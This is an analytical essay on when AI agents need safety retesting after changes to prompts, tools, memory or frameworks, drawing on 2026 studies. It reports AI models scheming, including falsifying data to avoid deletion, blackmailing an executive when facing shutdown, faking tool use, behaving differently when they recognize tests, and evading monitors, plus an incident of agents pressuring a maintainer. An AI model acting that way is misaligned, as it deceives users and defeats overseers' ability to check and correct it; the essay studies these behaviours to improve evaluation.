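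The FDA has run into this problem itself. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, not guidance, on medical devices that use generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA warned that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public in the FDA's paper, some about AI agents.

Advance approval best suits a company that builds a narrower product, such as a customer-service agent, because it can define its product's use much more easily than the model's developer can define the model's. But the company may know little about the model inside its product. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank's software and compliance teams and found that a company building on someone else's model is legally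 responsible for a high-risk system but often lacks the technical information to show that the system complies. If the model's developer replaces the weights, the company's plan for approved changes no longer has a valid starting point.

The FDA has suggested that model developers could file information about a model with the agency for device makers to rely on. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety. This seems right, since the file could save companies from repeating tests on the model without implying that a product is safe because its model is good.

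The model's developer also has no control over outside agent frameworks. Its plan does not bind customers who put the model into their own frameworks, and it may never find out that they have. The developer could name the frameworks in which it has tested the model and say that its figures do not apply elsewhere, but this would warn customers without controlling what they do. Even in Ferrario's hospital case, the hospital's own engineers were changing the triage system through a side channel while the provider was retraining it.

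Finally, a plan covers only the changes somebody foresaw and the failures somebody thought to test for. The spring 2026 changes to Claude Code illustrate both limits. A plan could easily have covered a lower default effort, but nobody would have listed the idle-session bug. The brevity line is more worrying because, if Anthropic had written its original internal tests into a plan, the line would have passed them and the company would have followed its plan in releasing it.

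## The view that monitoring should decide when to retest

A developer could monitor how the model behaves in use and retest when the observed misbehavior rate moves past a set limit, whatever the cause. By contrast, rules based on new weights, lists of changes, safety arguments or approved plans all start from a known change.

The main attraction of monitoring is that nobody has to notice the configuration change. Monitoring can reveal accidental drift, such as Claude Code's idle-session bug, through its effects. It also covers combinations that nobody thought to test. If a browser and a long context window together make an agent reckless, the misbehavior will appear among users who have both. Because monitoring uses the situations people bring to the model, nobody has to guess them. It therefore estimates the overall rate R, while a test estimates r(M, C, S) for a single configuration.

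OpenAI's records suggest that misbehavior rates change even while a model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked the weekly rates of 20 undesirable behaviors in ChatGPT. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and its successor. For the behaviors whose rates changed most, switching models mattered more. The researchers warn that OpenAI was updating system prompts and making other adjustments during those weeks, which complicates the comparison between models. Those adjustments are configuration drift, so they make the result more relevant here, although changes in what users asked for probably account for some of the variation.

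### Deployment Simulation

The most detailed public method for estimating misbehavior rates from real use is Deployment Simulation, the subject of OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company designed it to forecast how a new model will behave, so it is not live monitoring, but it uses recorded traffic as the test set and later traffic to check the forecast. It works as follows:

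1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehavior (in practice, a prompt for another model) and count the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
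5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. The 20 behaviors included unprompted misbehavior, such as lying about what a tool returned, and harmful compliance, such as helping with violent crime.

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The worst one for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11, so the forecast implied a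 fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and across all the releases studied it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time. A retest trigger is meant to catch these changes, though nobody knows in advance which behaviors will change.

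### Tests that models recognize

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for models to tell that they are being tested. Models often can tell, and some behave differently when they do, which is a problem for any retest. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations. The real conversations it mislabeled were mostly from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

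The model also reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

A retest could be falsely reassuring if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model falsifies records in 2% of runs when it takes a situation to be real and in 0.2% when it recognizes a test. A new system prompt raises the first rate to 4% and leaves the second unchanged. If the model recognizes nearly every test, the testers will measure about 0.2% before and after the change, no matter how many runs they do. A configuration change can also make a test easier or harder to recognize, which can change the measured rate even if behavior in use stays the same.

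### Agents with simulated tools

Replay is harder when the model takes actions as well as producing text. An agent's next step may depend on files, websites or command results that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools. The company took about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-5.4, and replayed them with the newer GPT-5.5 taking the final turn. The simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it was then, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. To test the simulation, OpenAI showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the judge mistook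 the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

They also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, which should reproduce the rates in the original records, and the replayed rates were close. Most of the forecasts for GPT-5.5 were higher.

### Comparing two configurations of one model

A developer could use the same replay to check a configuration change. It would take a sample D of recent conversations and generate each next reply twice with the same weights M, once in the old configuration C₁ and once in the new configuration C₂. The ratio

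r(M, C₂, D) / r(M, C₁, D)

estimates how much the change multiplies the misbehavior rate. This would suit a rewritten system prompt or a lower reasoning budget, because users would bring much the same requests to either version.

Williams and colleagues did not run this comparison, but their analysis of errors suggests how to do it. Most of their largest errors arose because the replay environment differed from the real product. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer should therefore replay the old configuration too, instead of comparing the new replay with old production records. Some of the environment's flaws will then affect both replays and cancel out. A flaw won't cancel if the change involves the thing the environment gets wrong, such as how a tool reports errors.

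Some companies already screen changes in a simpler way. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests new versions of its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes. The screen caught a setup that lacked the component for reading the model's tool calls. A hundred conversations can expose a breakage like that but not a small rise in a rare behavior. Nubank also replaces any tool that changes records with a stand-in that returns plausible answers, so the screen doesn't test the side effects of real tool calls.

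Replay is much less useful when the change is a new tool. The hypothetical office assistant that edits documents is about to gain email, so users have never asked it to write to a client. Replaying old conversations with email switched on will show the developer whether the assistant starts emailing people in the middle of document work. It won't show how the assistant handles the requests users will make once they know about the feature, and the simulator has no past emails to imitate. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden jumps in what a model can do. The developer could first release the tool to a few customers and build the replay from their conversations, but it would then be testing the tool on those customers.

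### A deployed agent that changed between releases

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. They used a checklist covering items such as conversation structure, delays and frozen video. The researchers combined the checklist scores into an index, measured its changes in standard deviations (SD), and compared these changes with the firm's release log.

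The agent was improving, although its raw scores rose by only 0.002 SD a month. A stricter reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 SD lower than the first reviewer did. After adjusting for this, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.53 SD over the period. Complaints to customer support are consistent with the adjusted figures, as tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

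The agent also changed when the log recorded no changes. Its largest single jump, 0.34 SD, came between the batches of May 21 and June 1, about seven weeks after the last production release. The firm may have changed a setting that the log did not cover, the vendor may have updated a model without changing its name, or the mix of applicants may have shifted. The data don't show which of these happened, but a rule that required a retest after each logged release would have missed the jump whatever its cause.

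Zhang and Esposito also estimate how long a measurement stays useful. In their model, the agent's quality wanders at random between measurements, so the variance of an estimate that is s weeks old is

P + q·s

where P is the variance right after the last measurement and q is the variance that each week adds. In their data, P is about 0.003 and q about 0.0074. The largest change they saw around a release was 0.20 SD, which corresponds to a variance of 0.04. The estimate becomes that uncertain after (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks. Other developers should not adopt five weeks as a rule. The plausible range runs from 1 week to 21, and the index moved in a few sudden steps, which the model treats as gradual wandering.

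The study measured quality rather than misbehavior, but its lesson about reviewers also applies to monitoring misbehavior. In the batches that both reviewers scored, the new reviewer flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often, despite being stricter overall. That difference is large relative to the adjusted critical-failure rate, which was between about 2.5% and 6.3%. A developer that replaces its automated grader with a newer model could likewise see the measured misbehavior rate fall with no change in the agent. To prevent this, the developer can grade a sample of transcripts with both graders and adjust for the difference.

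### How often alerts are right

A monitor can trigger a retest only by raising an alert, and many alerts are false. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Uber has run on its employees' AI agents for more than ten months. A cheap model screens over 10,000 sessions a day and passes suspicious ones to a more capable model, which can read a tool's source code and check company policy. Human analysts judged 34% of the alerts that reached them to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers.

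In the team's benchmark, the same system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. Much of the gap comes from long, complicated sessions, such as those analyzing a large codebase, that look suspicious but aren't. Li and colleagues say the monitor is meant to pass such cases on, and the benchmark is not designed to match how often each kind of incident occurs in practice.

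Checks that run before release have had similar results. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, report a four-month pilot in which 18 engineers used automated tests to find regressions (things a change had made worse) in agents under development. The tests raised 23 alerts, of which the engineers judged 8 genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. The findings led to 14 configuration changes. The paper's abstract counts all 23 alerts as regressions, but Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, report the three groups separately. They also describe a pilot of another system that logged events for about ten weeks. That pilot covered only 15 production tasks, and nobody had labeled the data, so the developers could not tell whether the system's drift detection worked.

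The more behaviors a developer monitors, the more false alarms it gets. Suppose it tracks 20 behaviors and raises an alert whenever a week's result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. Even if nothing has changed, it should expect an average of one false alert a week, with about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 (a Bonferroni correction) removes most of these alerts but makes real changes harder to detect. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found this trade-off in tests of five common tools for detecting drift in machine-learning systems. One tool raised alarms almost constantly on batches of fewer than about 200 samples.

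If every alert at Uber triggered a full retest, about half of the retests would follow false alarms. It would use fewer resources to have a person read the flagged sessions first, and to retest only when the reader confirms an alert or the number of confirmed cases rises.

### Agents that learn or keep memories

The argument for monitoring is strongest when no separate change exists to trigger a retest, as would happen if a model kept updating its weights while serving users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 blog post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Some users, many with legitimate reasons, object when it refuses a request, so it gradually learns to refuse less. No one attacked it or released an update, but the original test of its refusals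 no longer describes it.

One remedy in the post is a drift bound, under which a regulator would require the model to stay within some measurable distance of its tested state. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation, but nobody has a mature way to measure it. Frequent testing is also risky, because a model that learns from its interactions could learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without becoming safer. The post describes learning from interactions as still some way off for frontier models.

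Many AI assistants already have memory, which they keep as notes without changing the model's weights. These notes are part of the assistant's configuration, and a developer can inspect or delete them more easily than something the model has learned into its weights. But the notes differ for every user and may change in every session, so a rule to retest whenever they change would require constant retesting. If the rule ignored memory instead, changes to the notes would never trigger a retest.

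Written instructions can also go out of date without anyone editing them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a case study of rules that a software project kept for its coding agents. By October 14, 47 statements in the rules were no longer accurate. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited the files, a single pass caught about half of these on average, and three passes together caught 30. Nine passes by three Claude models all missed the same 12. The audits raised few false alarms, so they are useful for cleaning up the files, but an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the instructions are still accurate.

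Testing with an empty memory measures only how the assistant behaves with new users. A developer could borrow from Deployment Simulation by copying a sample of real users' memories, with their permission, into the test configuration and rerunning the tests every few months.

### Harm that monitoring finds late or misses

Monitoring detects misbehavior only after it has started. At Uber, the most common real problem was agent sessions exposing passwords or access keys outside the company, and the exposure had often happened before an alert appeared. Uber then added a filter that blocks such messages before they leave. About 97% of its flags were correct, partly because keys follow recognizable patterns. A plausible but false claim in a report has no such pattern, so a filter can't replace testing for most unprompted misbehavior.

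Severe acts may also be too rare to show up in monitoring. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviors that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. If an agent does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one case. Developers still need tests that try to provoke such acts.

The conversations a developer can see may leave out the configurations that have drifted furthest. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts and traffic from the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into products with their own prompts and agent frameworks. Outsiders see even less, and when the researchers replayed a public collection of older chats instead of recent private ones, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

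Using monitoring to decide when to retest also depends on the monitor working. Many graders read the model's written reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive, and future models may reason less openly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that the system OpenAI used in July 2026 to monitor its own agents had gaps, including several ways for an agent to avoid it. A configuration change can also open a gap. Uber's monitor reads the session files that three particular coding tools store on employees' computers. If a team moves to a fourth tool, the agent's behavior may change just when the monitor no longer covers its sessions, and the alert rate will fall.

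## How far misbehavior rates move when tools or instructions change

Several research groups have run controlled experiments that varied an agent's configuration or situation while keeping its weights fixed, and measured how much this affected the rate of unprompted misbehavior. Some changes had almost no effect, and others multiplied the odds of misbehavior by more than forty.

### One prompt passage and one tool

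Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, studied scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal its operators would not accept. They built four realistic settings where an agent had a chance to protect itself, gather resources or defend its goals. They ran each condition 100 times in most settings and 50 times in one.

The models almost never schemed, even under the strongest incentives. The exception was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which schemed in 3 of 100 runs in a budget setting. In those runs, the model recognized that its own deletion was the most cost-effective option and falsified data while giving the user a summary.

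The researchers then added passages to the system prompt that encouraged the model to take initiative and pursue goals. Passages designed to provoke scheming, taken from earlier safety tests, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 3% to 91%. Similar passages from commercial products, such as the coding tools Cursor and Codex, mostly left rates near zero. But one passage from Comet, an AI browser, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59% in the budget setting, and the model cited the passage in its reasoning to justify the deception.

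The effects of other factors are hard to measure when rates are near zero, so Hopman and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro with the Comet passage for their remaining experiments. The last column below converts their rates into odds.

| Gemini 3 Pro in the budget setting | Runs with scheming | Odds relative to the Comet passage |
|---|---|---|
| Comet passage, usual tools | 59% | 1 |
| No added passage | 3% | ÷ 47 |
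| Comet passage, file-editing tool removed | 7% | ÷ 19 |
| Comet passage, no tools at all | 63% | × 1.2 |
| Comet passage, model faces replacement, not deletion | 3% | ÷ 47 |
| Comet passage, model's analysis is one input among many | 7% | ÷ 19 |

The tool results are hard to turn into a rule. Removing the file-editing tool nearly eliminated the scheming, which would make sense if the model needed that tool to falsify the figures. But removing every tool, including that one, restored the rate, and nobody has explained why. Gemini 3 Pro schemed more with tools, while Google's smaller Flash model and xAI's Grok 4 schemed less. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash misbehaved less when it had fewer tools. The two experiments counted different kinds of misbehavior, but a developer who knew only that the tools had changed could not have predicted whether misbehavior would rise or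 fall.

A trigger that mentions tools should therefore cover removing them as well as adding them. In the sample plan for the office assistant, the developer tests each new tool with all the earlier ones switched on. If the developer later withdraws the newest tool, the assistant returns to a tested configuration. But if a customer switches off an older tool and keeps the newer ones, nobody has tested the resulting configuration, even though the assistant can do less than before.

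Safety measures can also raise misbehavior rates. Telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later increased scheming by as much as 25% in some conditions. The model's reasoning suggests that the message drew its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet before the user read it.

These experiments started from the combination that had produced an unusually high rate, so part of that 59% may be luck, which would make neighboring configurations look safer than they are. But luck cannot explain the difference between 59 and 7 runs in 100, or the return to 63. The more serious limit is that the tool results in the table come from one model, one passage and one setting.

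### Average effects across 23 models

Järviniemi and colleagues gave up this kind of detail to average over many models and situations. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments, and in each run they set the factors in their odds formula at random. The newest models were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Four of the twelve factors had the largest effects:

- whether the system prompt gave the model a goal
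- whether that goal conflicted with what the people in the scenario wanted
- whether the prompt told the model not to do things people would disapprove of
- whether the prompt told it to act independently or to consult people.

*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 for each of the first two factors, depending on how capable the models were. That would raise a misbehavior rate from 1% to about 1.5%. Three of the four factors are sentences in the system prompt, so a product team or an operator can change them at any time. Tools are not among the twelve factors studied, so the study doesn't show how a new tool would affect misbehavior rates.

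An average odds ratio of 1.5 is compatible with the odds ratio of 47 for the Comet passage. The formula roughly averages effects on a logarithmic scale. If an instruction multiplies the odds by 47 in one out of ten combinations of model and environment and has no effect in the other nine, its average odds ratio is 47^(1/10), or about 1.5. A developer who knows only the average cannot tell whether its own product is the combination with the large effect.

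The formula also leaves out much of what determines behavior. For a few combinations of model and environment, Järviniemi and colleagues estimated how well misbehavior could be predicted from a run's settings. A version of the formula with extra, environment-specific factors captured about half of that predictability on average, and the twelve factors alone often captured much less. Some of the rest may come from interactions between factors. The researchers made one small search for these, testing, for example, whether it mattered more that misbehavior would work when the model had a goal. They found nothing significant and looked no further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects. The tool results from Hopman and colleagues are a reason to doubt this, since removing one tool had a large effect when the others were present.

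### Incentives explain about half

The twelve factors fall into two groups of six. Strategic factors would matter to an agent that was deliberately pursuing a goal, such as whether anyone will review its actions or whether it faces replacement. The non-strategic group includes the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions about independence. To compare the groups, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the formula three times: with the strategic factors only, with the non-strategic factors only, and with all twelve. Let A, B and C be the improvements in fit over a formula with no factors. The strategic share is

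(A − B + C) / 2C

If A were 60, B were 50 and C were 100, the share would be 110/200, or 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%.

AISI cautions that the split depends on which factors the researchers chose, so the exact figure means little. The rough balance still matters for a reviewer who screens changes against a safety argument. The reviewer can ask whether a new feature gives the agent something to hide, but reasoning about incentives in this way can miss changes in behavior, because a large part of the variation comes from factors that do not alter the agent's incentives.

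The effects of incentives are also less certain. In the environment that contributed most to the effect of goal conflict, a manager asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and Järviniemi and colleagues count not sending it as unsanctioned behavior. Recent Claude models often asked the manager to confirm first, which many managers would welcome. When the researchers dropped the four environments where the behavior was easiest to explain innocently, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank a lot for the more capable half of the models. The effects of most other factors, including the instructions, hardly changed.

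### Goals, independence and persistence

A developer could almost name instructions about independence in advance as a class of change that affects misbehavior rates. Järviniemi and colleagues tried five versions, from telling the model to solve problems without human handholding to telling it to defer to people in difficult situations. The rate generally moved in the direction the wording suggested. Goal instructions and goal conflict were more consistent. Where either had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it raised the rate in 92% of cases.

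Hopman and colleagues' results fit this pattern in part. The Comet passage belonged to the class, as did the passages that brought Gemini 3 Pro's misbehavior rate to 91%. But so did most of the commercial passages, which had little effect. A trigger based on the class would have flagged the Comet passage along with several harmless ones. Those false alarms are tolerable if a flag leads to a short test, but they would waste a lot of work if it leads to a full retest.

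The edits that trigger a retest should include any change to what the agent should aim for, what it must not do, or when it should ask a person. One of the goal instructions stated that the company's mission was "to achieve concrete business results" and that practical outcomes took priority over abstract principles. An operator could write that into a customer-service prompt without thinking about safety. Deleting a sentence can matter as much as adding one, because instructions that discourage misbehavior were among the strongest influences.

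The effect of an added instruction depends on the model. In 2026, researchers re-ran a test that Anthropic had designed, in which an assistant facing shutdown discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 91% of runs, but only 9% when the prompt included an instruction not to jeopardize human safety. DeepSeek Chat did so in 72% of runs without the instruction and 74% with it. GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude models never resorted to blackmail with any of the prompts, including one with a statement that nobody would review their actions. An operator who relies on a safety instruction would need to measure its effect again after switching models.

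*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how goals and pressure affect scheming in 400 scenarios. Agents do an ordinary task with files and software tools, and the researchers can add a long-term goal, a threat for failing, hints about how to pursue the goal, or a statement about monitoring. With none of these, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. A threat alone added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81%, multiplying the odds by between 6 and 16. Telling three models that someone was monitoring their actions, but not their reasoning, raised their rates by about five points, much as the promise of review did in the budget setting.

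These effects are much larger than the 1.5 that AISI reports, partly because of the experiment's design. The experiment required long-term goals that conflicted with the task, and one was to "establish persistent access" and create dependencies that would keep the agent in use. An agent that pursues such a goal is partly doing what its prompt asked, so the result falls between unprompted misbehavior and harmful compliance. Few commercial prompts contain anything similar.

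The judge that labeled the runs is another problem. Ruan and colleagues checked it against human labels and report 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision (the share of flagged runs that really were scheming) and 100% recall (the share of scheming runs that were flagged). With perfect recall, accuracy can equal precision only if the judge wrongly flagged no runs or correctly cleared none. About 17% of the flagged runs were not scheming, so the judge must have cleared none. The check therefore does not show that the judge can recognize a run without scheming, and the 22% to 32% in the plainest condition may include many wrongly flagged runs. The large jump after adding a goal is harder to attribute to the judge, because the same judge labeled both conditions.

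### Rewording a prompt

The evidence so far suggests that changes in meaning affect misbehavior rates much more than changes in phrasing, so correcting a typo is probably not grounds for a retest. When Järviniemi and colleagues varied details within individual environments, rephrasing the user's request had practically no effect on misbehavior. Substantive changes, such as how serious a problem had to be before the model should report it, had large effects.

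One of their twelve factors, the name of the tag in which the model was supposed to write its reasoning, was almost purely a matter of wording. The eight names they tried made almost no difference, except that "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", a tag that appears often in published safety tests, had a small effect on the most capable models. Researchers had long suspected that models learn to behave differently when a prompt contains this tag. A trivial edit could matter if it makes a prompt look more or less like a test.

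A smaller 2026 experiment applied 26 rewordings to prompts that test for dishonesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy, and ran them on 14 models. In the sycophancy test, rewording a prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the same prompt did. The effects followed no consistent pattern across models or tests, except that presenting a request as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. The experiment had only two or three original prompts per test and four runs of each rewording, too few to separate small effects from noise. It also changed the user's words, not the system prompt.

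These results would support exempting an edit from retesting if someone has checked that it leaves the system prompt's meaning unchanged. They would not support exempting edits just because they are short, since changing "Ask before sending" to "Send without asking" alters only a few words but reverses the instruction.

### Searching for dangerous settings

Some agents let their owners rewrite much of the configuration. OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, stores its personality, its memory, notes about its user and a list of recurring chores in files that the owner can edit. Owners can also install skills, which are files that explain how to use an outside service. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) searched for ordinary-looking settings that would lead such an agent to do something harmful.

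They took the 473 most downloaded skills from a public collection and had a model propose a few harmful actions for each, 1,590 in all. For a skill that controls a speaker, one such action was raising the volume to unsafe levels. A second group of models then edited the agent's files, ran the agent with simulated tools, kept the most promising edits and repeated the process, testing up to 125 configurations per action. The edits could not ask for the harmful action or use tricks to bring it about.

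The search succeeded for 39.2% of the actions and for at least one action in 75.1% of the skills. It needed to change 2.5 files on average. A separate judge considered only 8.2% of the successful configurations malicious.

These are success rates for a search, and they would greatly overstate how often an ordinary owner's agent misbehaves. If each of 125 configurations had an independent 0.4% chance of producing the harmful action, a search through all of them would succeed about 39% of the time. The real search was also guided toward harmful behavior. Nöther and colleagues do establish that harmless-looking settings can produce harmful acts for most popular skills, so a reviewer who finds nothing alarming in a settings file has learned little about whether the agent will cause harm.

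They also describe recurring causes that could help decide when to retest. Agents sometimes took an ambiguous instruction in its most extreme sense, or made a mistake with a tool and then made it worse while trying to fix it. Agents acted without confirmation more often on scheduled chores than on direct requests. Running an agent on a schedule changes neither its tools nor its permissions, but it means no one is there to answer its questions.

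### From tuned scenarios to ordinary use

Most of these experiments used invented scenarios that the researchers adjusted until misbehavior appeared. Järviniemi and colleagues sometimes tried around a dozen modifications to one environment. They also weighted their random draws toward conditions that favor misbehavior, with a goal conflict in 75% of runs and encouragement to act independently in 70%. Their overall rate of 21% depends on those choices. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it, and they say their rates do not estimate how common scheming is in practice.

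Odds ratios might carry over to ordinary use better than misbehavior rates do. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a day and misbehaves in one of every 100,000, or about ten a day. A change with an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to about 15, and one with an odds ratio of 47 would raise it to about 470. But nobody has checked whether odds ratios from tuned scenarios hold at such low rates. Replaying real conversations in the old and new configurations could test this.

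There is reason to expect a poor match between effects measured in tests and effects in deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 said or suspected it was being tested in about 30% of the transcripts that Järviniemi and colleagues examined. The factors they varied also changed how often the Claude 4.5 models voiced this suspicion, with odds ratios of up to about 2, so part of a factor's measured effect may come from how real the scenario seemed.

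Many scenarios cannot show a change because the model never misbehaves in them. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in 5,309 runs across ten of the eleven environments. In the other, it had to compile a review and point out a wrong decision by an automated system. It failed to do so in 30% of 2,248 runs, though confusion about the task may explain some of those failures. A developer who retested GPT-5 in any of the first ten after a modest change would probably see zero again, even if the change had increased misbehavior elsewhere.

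Tuning a scenario on one configuration can also bias comparisons with another. If a developer adjusts a scenario until its current agent misbehaves, then changes the system prompt and reruns the scenario, the misbehavior rate will tend to fall even if the new prompt is no safer. This happens because some of the original misbehavior depended on incidental details of the old prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning their environments on randomly chosen models and settings. A developer could similarly tune its tests on a mixture of configurations, including some it does not plan to release.

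*AutoHoney* describes an automated way to make tests more realistic by planting opportunities for scheming in real codebases instead of invented companies. Misbehavior can also appear when nobody is trying to provoke it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 hacking exercise in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs appear to have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it.

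AISI names several parts of the setup that probably contributed to the misbehavior, but the exercise was not a controlled experiment, so it does not give an odds ratio for any of them. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in runs without that error. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it was too slow to revisit that judgment as the models became more capable.

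## How far safety results carry over to another agent framework

Moving a model into another agent framework changes many settings at once, including the system prompt, the tools, how much of a long session stays in the model's context, and when the agent stops to ask a person. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how this affects safety. Gringras built three frameworks and found that two of them hardly changed models' safety scores. Lee and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into an agent for drug discovery, and the model's compliance with harmful chemistry requests rose from 2% to 72%.

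### Six models in four configurations

Gringras published his hypotheses and statistical methods before collecting his 62,808 answers. He tested four configurations. In the first, the model answered without a framework. In the second, a reasoning framework, it could reason for up to five rounds before answering. In the third, a critic framework, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer, which the first copy could revise up to twice. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split each question into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the results.

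The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones that sound alarming.

| Configuration | Safe answers | Difference from the bare model, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 72.8% | | |
| Reasoning | 72.1% | −0.7 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 72.2% | −0.6 | −1.3 to 0.0 |
| Map-reduce | 65.5% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

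An equivalence margin is the largest difference between two rates that a tester will treat as no difference. Gringras set his at two points in advance, and the intervals for the reasoning and critic frameworks lie entirely within it. The reasoning framework's drop of 0.7 points is statistically significant because the sample is large, but it is too small to matter by his standard.

He also calculated that the choice of framework explains only 0.4% of the variance in the answers, while the choice of benchmark explains 19.3%. The first figure makes frameworks sound irrelevant, but a rough calculation from the table shows how little it says about the size of a change. The four rates differ from their average of 70.65% by 2.15, 1.45, 1.55 and −5.15 points, so the variance between them is

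(0.0215² + 0.0145² + 0.0155² + 0.0515²) / 4 ≈ 0.0009

Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so the variance of single answers is 0.7065 × 0.2935, or about 0.207. Dividing the variance between frameworks by this number gives 0.4%. A seven-point drop in one framework out of four is enough to produce that figure. By the same arithmetic, a framework that doubled a misbehavior rate from 1% to 2% would explain less than 0.2% of the variance.

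The averages also hide large differences between models. The critic framework, which passed the equivalence test, lowered Mistral Large 2's overall score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 3.7. On the bias questions alone, it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 11.9 points.

Sycophancy changed the most, and the map-reduce framework made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 Maverick less so. Each question described a person, often with political views, and then asked for the model's opinion. When Opus split up a question, it copied the person's views or values into the sub-questions about half the time, and Llama did so about a quarter of the time. Opus resisted the person's opinion in 18.7% of the cases where it had copied their views or values and in 46.0% of the others, compared with 49.0% without a framework. Gringras did this analysis afterwards, with pattern-matching software,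 and calls it exploratory. If it is right, nobody could have predicted the effect from the framework's code alone, because it depended on what each model wrote in the sub-questions.

### Test format as a confounder

A confounder here is something other than the model's behavior that changes with the framework and affects the score. Gringras found one by tracing the cause of the map-reduce drop. Three of his four benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce passed the answer options to at most 4% of the calls that did the work. The model therefore almost always answered its sub-questions without seeing the options, and then had to choose one.

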